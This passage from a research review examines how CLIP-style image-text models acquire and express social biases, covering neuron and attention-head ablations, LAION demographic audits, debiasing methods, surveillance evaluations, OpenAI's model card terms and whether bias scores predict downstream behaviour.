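Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, showed that overlapping concepts can cause wrong labels. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, they found neurons that were each linked to unrelated things, such as yachts and convertibles. They generated pictures of one subject together with objects that shared neurons with a second subject, to make CLIP mistake the first for the second. CLIP labelled about 23 of 100 dog pictures "deer", compared with fewer than one in 100 when they picked the neurons at random. For four other pairs, such as ships and trucks, the method produced the wrong label for only 5 to 8 pictures in 100. The classifier had only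 two possible labels, so these rates would probably be lower with a longer list.

Goh and colleagues write that a neuron for a sensitive topic "doesn't necessarily mean a network will be prejudiced". They note that a neuron for hate speech could help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. Still, they treat such neurons as a warning sign of possible bias.

The researchers came closer to a causal test with emotion words. They calculated which neurons had the largest weights for captions such as "I feel pressured" and found that a neuron for Asian culture contributed to that caption. For each emotion word they charted, they then raised the top neuron's activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the word's score rose. This shows that those neurons can affect a score, but not how often they change the label of a real photograph.

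### What would show a causal role

OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 with the study, so researchers can test unit 1257. They could classify FairFace images with the developers' 21 labels, then repeat the test with the unit fixed at its average activation. If the unit causes the insulting animal labels, those labels should become rarer on Black faces. The drop should be larger than on other faces, and larger than when the researchers fix randomly chosen neurons. Raising the unit's activation on faces that had a correct label should make animal labels more common.

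The test should use RN50x4 throughout, because the 14 per cent figure comes from a different encoder, ViT-L/14. Unit 1257 in a layer of ViT-L/14, if it exists, need not respond to the same things as unit 1257 in RN50x4. The two models may have similar associations because both learned from WIT, but Goh and colleagues found that CLIP models differ even in which regions of the world they form neurons for.

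Finding no change after holding a neuron's activation constant would not rule out the association, because many neurons can carry the same information. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all the neurons in one layer of ViT-B/32 with averages, and the model still classified 52.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they instead averaged the neurons' calculated contributions to the output, so that later layers could not compensate, accuracy was only 29.6 per cent. Later layers could also compensate when a single neuron is held constant, which would hide its usual role.

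Researchers can't always trace an ability of CLIP to a single neuron. OpenAI's staff noticed that CLIP often recognised their own photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. The ability also didn't seem to break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They believe the information is spread over many neurons, perhaps as a direction in the space of activations. A bias could be stored in the same way, so searching single neurons can reveal some associations but can't show that a model is free of others.

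### Tracing gender bias to attention heads

In March 2026, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* both searched for biased components and tested their effect on labels. It used OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, not OpenAI's model. The encoder has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, 384 in all. Each head gathers information from patches of the picture and adds its result to a running total that becomes the embedding.

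The method builds on Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Before rescaling, the embedding u is a sum of the starting value u₀, the heads' contributions c and the contributions m of the layers' other processing blocks:

u = u₀ + Σ c(layer, head) + Σ m(layer)

A caption's score is the product of its embedding with u, so a researcher can calculate how much each head adds to it directly. Gandelsman and colleagues found that almost all of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers. The 2026 study therefore focused on these, in the following steps:

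1. The researchers averaged the text embeddings of five phrases for each of 42 occupations and six groups: male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older.
2. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over all pictures of people in that occupation. They then measured its cosine similarity to the occupation and to each group.
3. They flagged heads that matched one group clearly better than the others and also had some connection to the occupation.
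4. They tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for these two conditions and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy.
5. They replaced each flagged head's contribution with its average over all the pictures, which researchers call mean ablation. The head then adds the same amount to every embedding, whatever the picture shows.
6. They repeated the ablation with random heads from the same layers, ten times.

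The researchers separately searched thousands of text descriptions for those that best explained the variation in each head's output. The results for L23H4, a flagged head in the last layer, included descriptions of gender.

The measure of bias was Cramér's V, which for two genders is √(χ²/N), where N is the number of pictures. It is 0 if men and women get the same mix of predicted occupations and 1 if no occupation is predicted for both men and women.

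| Heads removed | Bias measured | V | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gender | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| 4 gender heads | Gender | 0.362 | 64.72% |
| 4 random heads | Gender | 0.381 | 64.16% |
| None | Age | 0.224 | 64.30% |
| 3 age heads | Age | 0.222 | 64.50% |
| 3 random heads | Age | 0.226 | 63.87% |

Removing the four gender heads lowered V by 0.019, or 5 per cent, and slightly raised accuracy. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same pictures, which tends to exaggerate the effect. But V varied by only about 0.002 between random sets of heads, so picking the best result is unlikely to explain the fall for gender, though it could explain the fall of 0.002 for age.

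The overall V of 0.381 is very unlikely to be an average over occupations, because only nurses and doctors have a V that high. If it comes from pooling all the pictures, it also reflects that some jobs in the set have more men than women, an imbalance that a good classifier should reproduce. The results for single occupations are therefore easier to interpret. The next table shows how the model labelled 179 female and 180 male doctors, in per cent.

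| Heads removed | Women: "doctor" | Women: "nurse" | Men: "doctor" | Men: "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| L23H4 only | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| All four | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Removing L23H4 alone almost doubled the share of female doctors who were correctly labelled and hardly changed the results for men. Even with all four heads removed, the model still labelled most of the female doctors as nurses. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 improved and 7 got worse. Among craftspeople, accuracy rose from 31.6 to 41.1 per cent for women and fell from 41.5 to 38.6 per cent for men. The study therefore presents ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than cure it.

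This resolves the causal question for gender and some occupations in this model, because changing one head's output changed the labels, mainly for women, while the pictures and captions stayed the same. It does not show that L23H4 carries only gender, since ablation removes everything the head contributes. It also provides no evidence about unit 1257, which is linked to skin colour and animals and belongs to a different kind of encoder trained on other data.

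### Age and the same head

The results for age were different. The model recognised 89.3 per cent of young guards but only 44.8 per cent of older ones, and removing the three age heads left the figure for older guards unchanged. V for guards rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. According to the study, age bias may be spread over more of the network, but the search may also have missed the right heads. The sample had only 29 older guards, so a single picture changes the accuracy for that group by more than three percentage points.

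L23H4 was also one of the three age heads. Removing all three lowered gender bias by 0.015 but age bias by only 0.002, which suggests that the search for age heads had mostly found a gender head again.

The study states that no earlier work had tried to find the components responsible for demographic bias in such encoders, but Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, had already singled out L23H4 in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. They used artificial pictures of men and women at work and looked for heads that contributed more to wrong answers than to right ones when a person's gender went against the stereotype. Removing the flagged heads reduced the average gender gap in accuracy from 12.9 to 10.7 points. Two different methods, using different sets of pictures, led to the same head, which makes a chance result much less likely.

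Yeo and colleagues also removed the gender heads they had identified before searching FairFace for ten descriptions, including "criminal", "evil" and "friendly". The average MaxSkew of the top 1,000 results fell from 0.301 to 0.262 for ViT-L/14, which means the more common gender's share fell from roughly 68 to 65 per cent. In the smaller ViT-B/16, that share fell from about 68 to 59 per cent. The heads therefore influence which faces match these descriptions, but most of the imbalance in the larger model has another source.

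In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried a finer intervention on CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an encoder's output as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each entry is more likely to represent one thing. They found entries that were active for at least 90 per cent of pictures of one gender but not of the other, and set the strongest ones to zero. They then converted the list back into the encoder's format and mixed it with the original output. In searches for occupations with the high-resolution ViT-L/14, this lowered the gender MaxSkew from 0.315 to 0.204.

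Switching off ordinary neurons linked to gender, which is closer to the test needed for unit 1257, lowered the skew for occupations to 0.235 but raised it for activities from 0.232 to 0.260. Neurons that respond to gender affect CLIP's search results, but switching them off can make the results more or less balanced, depending on the search terms.

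## What the training data explain

Radford and colleagues attribute CLIP's social biases to its training data. That dataset, WIT, has not been released, so outsiders can test this explanation only on models trained on public data, mainly LAION's. Some researchers have counted who appears in LAION's images and studied how the captions describe them. Others have changed the data or corrected a trained model, then measured how much of the bias remained.

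### Who appears in LAION

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, researchers labelled almost everyone they could find in the 376 million images still online when they downloaded the set in 2022. The program YOLO11 drew a box around each person. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender is hard to recognise in them. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million images. One person checked 200 images and found an object boxed as a person in 10 per cent of them and a missed person in 7.5 per cent.

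The researchers used three AI models that can answer questions about pictures to label a sample of the boxes by gender and race. To find enough examples of each race, they had searched the captions for country names and related terms. They kept mostly the boxes on which all three models agreed and used them to train two classifiers based on SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP.

The gender classifier was right on 95 per cent of the pictures in one human-labelled set and 90 per cent in another. To check the race classifier, two people labelled 648 images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.638 between the classifier and the people and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but people often disagree about what race someone appears to be.

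The classifiers labelled about 42 per cent of the boxes male and 35 per cent female. They labelled about 28 per cent White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes got no race label because the picture was unclear.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled a million web addresses from LAION's largest collection. Fewer than half still led to the original image. They found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse and labelled each with two classifiers, the one Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on FairFace and the widely used program DeepFace. By both sets of labels, people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented and 50 to 60 per cent of the faces were White, but the labels differed on other points.

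| | FairFace classifier | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 57 to 61% | over 70% |
| Age group it favours | 20–29 | 30–39 |
| Women over-represented | below 30 | below 40 |
| Asian and Middle Eastern faces | fewer Asian, more Middle Eastern | more Asian, fewer Middle Eastern |
| Black women | slightly over-represented | under-represented |

The two estimates of the share of men differ by at least nine percentage points, while the sampling error is at most about half a point, so a larger sample would not settle how many of the faces are male. In LAION-400M, men made up about 55 per cent of the people labelled male or female, which is closer to the FairFace classifier's figure. However, that count was of whole people rather than faces, and it came from a different collection.

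Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also classified facial expressions. To measure how often a group g and an expression e occur together, they used Ducher's Z, which for a positive association is

Z = [p(g and e) − p(g)·p(e)] / [min(p(g), p(e)) − p(g)·p(e)]

Z is 0 if two attributes are unrelated and 1 if they overlap as much as possible. For men and anger it was 0.42, which means that if 60 per cent of all faces were male, about 77 per cent of the angry faces would be. Women were over-represented among happy faces, with a Z of 0.19. The researchers treat the agreement between the FairFace classifier and DeepFace as evidence that the data contain such patterns. But all the emotion labels came from a third program, which matched the human labels on only 66 per cent of its own test pictures. If that program tends to label men's neutral faces as angry, both comparisons contain the same error.

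### Crime words and negative captions

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, the researchers collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with the whole dataset. Men's share was 57 per cent higher than expected. By race, the differences were:

| Group | Change from expected share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
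| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appeared with crime words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest. This is consistent with Hamidieh and colleagues' finding that a model trained on LAION-2B strongly matched Middle Eastern faces with the word "terrorist". The researchers also used VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative by its words. It rated 40 per cent of the non-neutral captions for Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any racial group. By gender, the figures were 33 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women.

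A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a victim, a judge or an actor in a crime film rather than a criminal. The race classifier could also have inflated the Middle Eastern figure. It was trained on pictures with country names in their captions, and if many of those were news photographs of soldiers and police, it may partly recognise such scenes rather than faces.

For race, these counts only partly match the developers' results, although the study presents them as confirmation. In the developers' test, White faces got crime labels more often than faces of any other group, but in LAION's captions White people appear with crime words less often than expected. WIT may differ from LAION in this respect. If it does not, the captions cannot explain the high White rate, and the weak "White" label discussed earlier becomes a more likely cause.

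### Predicting a model's gender bias from its captions

The same researchers then checked whether the gender balance of a word in the captions predicts a model's bias. They took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share f that showed women. They scored the model's bias with an effect size d, as in the association tests, which is positive if the word fits pictures of women better than pictures of men. They fitted a straight line, d̂ = a + b·f, and measured how closely the scores d followed it:

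R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − mean of d)²

R² is 1 if every word lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average score. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets. The results were similar across 12 CLIP-style models. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. For race, the researchers reached no conclusion because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

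This is good evidence that these models' gender bias is related to their captions, but it does not show that they are only as biased as their data. Suppose women appear in 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the pictures for three occupations. One model gives the occupations scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and another gives them −0.8, 0 and 0.8. R² is 1 for both models, although the second model's gaps are four times as large.

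The fit also doesn't show that changing the captions would remove the predicted share of the bias. The researchers acknowledge that a word may also pick up gender indirectly, from other words that often appear beside it. Some of the 30 to 40 per cent of variation that the line doesn't explain must come from labelling errors and from words with few captions, so that variation isn't necessarily amplification by the model.

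LAION kept only image-text pairs that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model scored as a good match. If that model matched the word "nurse" better with women than with men, the filter would have discarded pictures of male nurses more often than pictures of female nurses. Some of the imbalance in LAION may therefore come from CLIP's bias rather than from the web.

### Comparing 131 models

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models, nine of them OpenAI's, trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 association tests on each model. The tests measured whether the model associates pleasant words or pictures more closely with flowers than with insects, with musical instruments than with weapons, with European Americans than with African Americans, with women than with men, and with young people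 than with old people. They then used a regression to estimate how the effect size d depended on the dataset, the architecture and the sizes of the model and dataset.

Only the choice of dataset had a significant effect. The average effect size was 0.35 higher for models trained on WIT and 0.33 higher for those trained on LAION than for models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced names with "person". The similar figures give some support for using LAION as a substitute for WIT. The highest figure, 0.61, was for DFN, for which a neural network had selected the best pairs. Filtering therefore does not automatically reduce bias, and these filters were designed to improve accuracy rather than fairness.

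Two of the five kinds of test involve no people, so a higher average does not always mean more social bias. More accurate models separated flowers from insects and instruments from weapons more cleanly, with correlations between accuracy and effect size of 0.44 to 0.82. For race, the only significant correlation was 0.35, in the tests that used images alone. A dataset could therefore rank as more biased partly because it produces better models. CC12M is among the smallest datasets, so its low score may reflect weaker models as well as the missing names.

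When Ghate and colleagues compared faces with words, the combination closest to zero-shot classification, the average race effect was reversed, with African American faces closer to the pleasant words. A general measure of pleasantness can miss a specific association such as the one with "terrorist".

### Poorer and non-Western households

Bias can also affect pictures without people in them. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested CLIP on Dollar Street, a set of 38,479 photographs of household items and activities from homes in 63 countries. The set records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They used CLIP to compare each picture with a caption naming its topic, such as "This is a photo of a toilet", and divided the pictures into four income groups of about equal size.

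They also measured how many of a topic's pictures a search would find. For a topic with 100 pictures, for example, they took the 100 pictures with the highest cosine similarity to the caption and counted how many belonged to the topic. The table's last column gives the share of "toilet paper" pictures that the search found. The other columns give the average cosine similarity over all topics.

| Monthly income in dollars | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14, trained on LAION | "Toilet paper" found |
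|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 | 7.3% |
| 195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 | 36.7% |
| 694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 | 69.9% |
| 2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 | 86.5% |

The gaps in cosine similarity are small, but a search ranks pictures from all households together, so small differences can exclude many pictures from the results. Across all topics, the search missed 86.5 per cent of the pictures from the poorest group. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results were in Africa, and most of the ten had low average incomes, so the country results do not separate the effect of region from that of income.

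Part of the gap comes from how Dollar Street labels its pictures. It names an object by its use, so "toilet paper" includes grass, leaves and newspaper. *Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives*, the University of Michigan's article on the study, reports a cosine similarity of 0.20 for a wooden container labelled "refrigerator" and 0.29 for a modern built-in fridge. A model that has learned what English speakers usually call a refrigerator will score the container lower. It would probably do so even if it were trained on many pictures from poor households, unless the captions also called such containers "refrigerators".

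Nwatu and colleagues did not count how often poorer homes appear in the training data, but they warned that screening images with CLIP could exclude pictures from poorer groups. LAION had already screened images with CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. A fixed threshold removes a larger share of the pictures from a group with lower average scores, so models trained on the filtered set have fewer pictures of that group to learn from.

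### Four attempts to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce bias at different stages. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) balanced the training data, and *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) changed which near-duplicate images to keep. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) did not change the training data and instead added learned prompts to a finished model. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) corrected the model separately for each search.

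The table gives one gender result from each study. MaxSkew measures the largest surplus in search results, where 0 is best.

| Method | Measure of bias | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Largest gender gap for any occupation, FairFace | 38.8 → 29.9 points | ImageNet: 77.0 → 77.5% |
| FairDeDup | Average gender gap in recognising occupations, FACET | 10.4 → 10.9 points | ImageNet, top five: 89.9 → 89.7% |
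| Learned prompts | MaxSkew, FairFace | 0.233 → 0.113 | Flickr search, top five: 85.9 → 88.5% |
| Test-time correction | MaxSkew, UTKFace | 0.114 → 0.050 | ImageNet: 68.3 → 68.7% |

The methods can't be ranked from these figures because the measures, models and test pictures differ.

### Balancing the data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues worked at Google and used WebLI, its own collection of image-text pairs. They wanted to equalise the numbers of men and women and to remove the link between gender and occupation. For an occupation r, the link in the data is

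gap(r) = | P(r | woman) − P(r | man) |

Their algorithm gives each pair a probability of being kept, chosen to bring these gaps close to zero while removing as few pairs as possible. If "pilot" appears mostly with men, the algorithm discards some of those pairs. It removed about 10 per cent of the data. In one version they also balanced related words, such as "computer" and "briefcase", because a model might link pilots with men indirectly, through cockpits and machines.

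A study of more than 150 models, most of them trained on a billion image-text pairs, found that balancing the training data reduced two kinds of bias: a general preference for "man" over "woman" on ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people, and the link between gender and occupation. Balancing the related words as well further reduced the general preference but made the occupation link worse. Using balanced data for only the last tenth of training was enough to correct the general preference. The occupation link depended on the total time spent on balanced data, so a short correction at the end had less effect on it.

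These experiments provide causal evidence, which a linear fit cannot, because the researchers changed the data and the bias fell, though much of it remained. The figures in the table come from a SigLIP model that trained for longer, on ten billion examples, after the researchers had filtered out poorly matched pairs. Given a picture of a man and one of a woman, the model chose which showed, for example, a nurse. For the occupation with the largest gap between how often it chose the man and the woman, balancing the data reduced that gap by 23 per cent on FairFace, 12 per cent on UTKFace and 28 per cent on MIAP, a set of everyday photographs. These reductions are much smaller than an R² of 0.6 or 0.7 might suggest, though the tests differ and the balancing was imperfect.

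Without balancing, longer training strengthened the occupation link. The models trained on LAION-2B-en were also trained for longer than those trained on LAION-400M, so training length may explain part of any difference between them.

In the standard CLIP models, balancing improved classification but made image search worse. Balancing had removed many pictures of people, which are common in the search tests but rare in ImageNet. The SigLIP model improved on both tasks. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still conclude that balancing is not enough on its own.

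### Choosing which duplicates to keep

Web collections contain many near-identical pictures, and removing them reduces the computation needed for training. An existing method, SemDeDup, uses CLIP embeddings to group similar images and keeps one from each set of near-duplicates. Slyman and colleagues trained one ViT-B/16 on all of LAION-400M and another on the half that SemDeDup kept. With the deduplicated data, the average gender gap in recognising occupations rose from 10.4 to 11.3 points, and the largest gap for any occupation rose from 30.3 to 34.6.

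FairDeDup uses a list of 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone and race. For each set of near-duplicates, it finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the image that best matches that description. This lowered the average gap to 10.9 points and the largest to 29.8. In searches of FairFace, MaxSkew for race fell from 0.432 with the full data to 0.372 with FairDeDup. MaxSkew for age rose from 0.241 to 0.296 with FairDeDup but fell to 0.224 with SemDeDup.

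FairDeDup therefore mostly keeps the removal of duplicates from harming gender balance, and does not make the model much fairer than training on the full dataset does. This is uncertain because the researchers report only one model for each dataset, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models trained on half the data also had half as many training steps.

### Learned prompts

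Berg and colleagues added two learned tokens to the start of each text query and left the rest of a ViT-B/16 unchanged. During training, a small second network learned to predict the gender of a face from its similarity to captions such as "a photo of a smart person", and the researchers adjusted the tokens to make this harder. Training the tokens for that aim alone reduced MaxSkew by 69 per cent, but it also reduced the quality of image search by 25 per cent. They therefore also trained the tokens to match ordinary pictures with their captions.

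The combined method roughly halved MaxSkew, equivalent to the more common gender's share of the results falling from about 63 to 56 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 1 per cent. Image search improved, but this probably has little to do with fairness, since the tokens had been trained on pictures from the same Flickr collection.

Berg and colleagues also repeated the developers' test with the 21 labels. The table gives the percentage of faces with a crime label.

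| Group | ViT-L/14, developers' test | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 with learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 14.9 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The learned prompts nearly halved the rate of crime labels for White faces and reduced the rates for other groups too, but White faces were still about nine times as likely as Black faces to get a crime label.

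The unmodified ViT-B/16 gave a non-human label to only 0.2 per cent of Black faces, and the learned prompts raised this to 0.8 per cent. In the developers' test, the figure was 14.4 per cent. OpenAI had trained both models on WIT, so the training data alone cannot explain the developers' best-known result, which must also depend on the encoder, the exact wording of the captions or both.

### Correcting each search

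Han and colleagues' method estimates whether a query is likely to produce a biased result by finding the query's best match and checking whether that match is almost as close to descriptions of gender, race or age as it is to the query. If so, the method adjusts the text encoder in ten small steps, which reward good matches and penalise candidates from over-represented groups. It resets the model before the next query.

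Searches of FACET changed most, with MaxSkew for gender falling from 0.478 to 0.053. If the target is an equal split, that is a fall from about 81 to 53 per cent men. About two-thirds of the people in FACET look masculine, so a random ranking would also have been far from equal. MaxSkew for age on FACET barely fell, from 0.744 to 0.742. For race on UTKFace, using ViT-B/32, MaxSkew fell by half, but NDKL, which also accounts for the order of the results, rose from 0.213 to 0.281.

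In the paper's main result for ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3 to 70.4 per cent and bias fell. Most of the accuracy gain came from using the larger ViT-L/14 to score the matches. When the researchers used a ViT-B/16 instead, accuracy rose only to 68.7 per cent, but bias fell just as much.

The correction is also slow. An ordinary query took 4.5 milliseconds, a query that the method classified as neutral took 111, and one that it corrected took 467. The method separated neutral from sensitive queries almost perfectly in the researchers' test, but they had labeled every query on the datasets of people as sensitive and every ImageNet query as neutral.

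## Surveillance tests, terms of release and bias in use

CLIP's developers acknowledged that counting labels and comparing embeddings can reveal associations the model has learned, but not what happens when someone relies on its output. They argued that researchers need to study bias in a particular use, because the harm depends on whom a system classifies and what its operators do with the answers. They examined one use, surveillance, and wrote that they chose it for its importance to society, not out of enthusiasm for it.

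### Camera footage and celebrities

The developers took 515 images from 12 sequences of outdoor camera footage and captioned them by hand. CLIP had to choose the caption that described the main scene, such as an empty car park, from at least six options. It was right 91.8 per cent of the time. The developers then added at least one nearly correct caption to each list, such as a car park with a red car when the car was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent, and CLIP chose the nearly correct caption for 40.7 per cent of the images.

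Those two figures add up to 91.8, the original accuracy, so CLIP apparently recognised the kind of scene as often as before. But when it did, it got the detail right in only about 56 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing between two captions. In a third test, CLIP's results were near random when it had to decide whether a small feature was present, such as a person standing in a corner. One likely reason is that the image encoder shrinks every picture to a few hundred pixels across, which leaves very few for a distant person. The 91.8 per cent therefore depends on captions that were easy to tell apart.

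In the second experiment, the developers used about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a public set of celebrity pictures. CLIP named the person correctly 59.2 per cent of the time when choosing from 100 names, and 43.3 per cent with 1,000 names. Commercial celebrity-recognition services do better, but nobody had trained CLIP to identify people, and it could only have learned these names from captions on the web. The developers expected later models to need fewer pictures of a person to do the same.

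Identifying passers-by on camera would be harder than the developers' test, which included only people on its list of names. Most passers-by are not on any such list, but CLIP would still give each of them the name of the listed person who matched best.

CLIP's developers concluded that it had little appeal for common surveillance tasks. Large labelled datasets and specialised models already exist for facial recognition, and CLIP does not mark where in a picture an object is. It could still help with niche tasks that have no specialised model, because using it takes no training data and less skill. Someone searching footage for a particular kind of banner, for example, could type a description of it.

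The developers measured what CLIP could do in surveillance, but they did not break down either experiment by race or gender to see whether its mistakes would affect some groups more than others. Their argument that bias should be judged in use therefore remained untested.

### What the model card excludes

In the model card, OpenAI puts every deployed use of CLIP out of scope, whether commercial or not. It also advises against undeployed uses, such as searching a closed collection of images, unless the user has tested the model on that material with a fixed list of categories. It explains that CLIP's performance varies greatly with the categories used. It limits use to English, the only language in which it had evaluated the model.

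OpenAI rules out using CLIP for surveillance and facial recognition in every case, however well the model might perform. The only reason it gives is that such uses "can be premature currently" because testing norms and checks are lacking. That would justify delaying these uses but not excluding them permanently.

OpenAI released CLIP's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in stages. The original model card, in OpenAI's code repository, lists the stages.

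| Date | Models released |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50, ViT-B/32 |
| March 2021 | RN101, RN50x4 |
| July 2021 | RN50x16, ViT-B/16 |
| January 2022 | RN50x64, ViT-L/14 |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14 for images 336 pixels wide |

The developers ran the animal and crime test on ViT-L/14, which OpenAI did not release until almost a year after they published the results. Until then, outsiders could repeat the test only on other models. A staged release gives people time to find problems before the most capable version is out, but it offers no protection afterwards because OpenAI cannot recall files that others have copied.

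The card's exclusions also seem to be advice more than binding terms. timm's *resnet101_clip.openai*, a copy of one of these models in a popular open-source collection, has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. OpenAI's own ViT-L/14 page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 6.4 million downloads in one month. Many of these may be automatic or repeated, and the count does not measure how people used the files.

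Makers of open CLIP-style models adopted the research-only wording. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* cites OpenAI's card and describes the model as a research output. Yet *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) lists the second version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, among the projects built with OpenCLIP.

### Does a bias score predict behaviour?

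Two studies appear to conflict on whether a bias score for CLIP predicts how a product built on it will behave. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found that bias in the embeddings carries over strongly into search results. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found no reliable link between the bias of CLIP models and that of larger systems built on them.

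| | Ghate and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2 | 10 open CLIP-style models |
| Embeddings | Unchanged | Adapted to a language model |
| Use | Matching pictures with texts | Answering questions about pictures, writing captions |
| Each correlation compares | Pictures or texts within one model | The 10 models |
| Correlations | 114, average 0.83 | 28, highest 0.61, none significant |

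Both studies used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Search results from the same embeddings

In one experiment, Ghate and colleagues used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, with 1,000 images for each of six combinations of race and gender. They gave every image an association score, which compared its cosine similarity to the 25 most positive words in a dictionary with its similarity to the 25 most negative. The model then retrieved the 500 best matches for the image from about 20,000 words, each in a sentence such as "This is the word happy." People had already rated how pleasant each word was, and the researchers used the average rating of the 500 words as their measure of bias in use.

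Within each group, images with lower association scores also tended to retrieve more unpleasant words, with an average correlation of 0.81. The other experiments reversed the direction of the search or looked at which groups it returned, and their average correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.94.

A high correlation is almost inevitable here because both measures come from the same cosines. If an image has higher cosines with positive words than with negative ones, more positive words will be in the top 500. Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the correlation varies in strength. When BLIP-2 used phrases naming a group to search for photographs, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. A phrase's association score therefore does not perfectly predict how pleasant the pictures it retrieves will be, but the two measures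 still overlap by design.

The correlations also provide little information about differences between groups. If every image of a Black woman retrieved words that were one point less pleasant, while the association scores stayed the same, the order of the images within the group and the correlation would not change. The researchers reached 1,000 images per group by blending portraits, so the images do not represent 1,000 different people. The CFD has only 52 Asian men, for example.

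In separate averages for each group, Black women had the most negative association with pleasantness (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31), while Asian women had the most positive (1.21). Ghate and colleagues standardised these scores, which puts any set of differences on a common scale, so the scores show the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps. Even the order may depend on the test materials. In the comparison of 131 CLIP models, tests that matched faces with words placed African American faces closer to the pleasant words.

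Ghate and colleagues also conclude that bias carries over more in larger models. For pictures and words unrelated to social groups, the correlation reached 0.88 in ViT-L/14 and 0.80 in ViT-B/32. But this compares only one pair of CLIP models, and a higher correlation means the two measures agree more closely, not that the larger model is more biased.

### Ten models joined to a language model

Ramos and colleagues began with 29 CLIP-style models and picked ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to Phi-3, a language model from Microsoft, through a small network that converts image embeddings into a form Phi-3 can use. They trained only this connecting network, first on 558,000 captioned pictures and then on questions and instructions. They used the same training data and settings for all ten, so the finished systems differed mainly in their CLIP model.

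They measured bias before and after in two ways. The first was the difference in performance between groups, such as whether a model found the right caption as often for pictures of women as for pictures of men. The second was how strongly the output depended on a person's gender, skin tone or similar traits. They measured this dependence by the MaxSkew of search results for the CLIP models, and by how much people's traits influenced the answers and captions for the finished systems.

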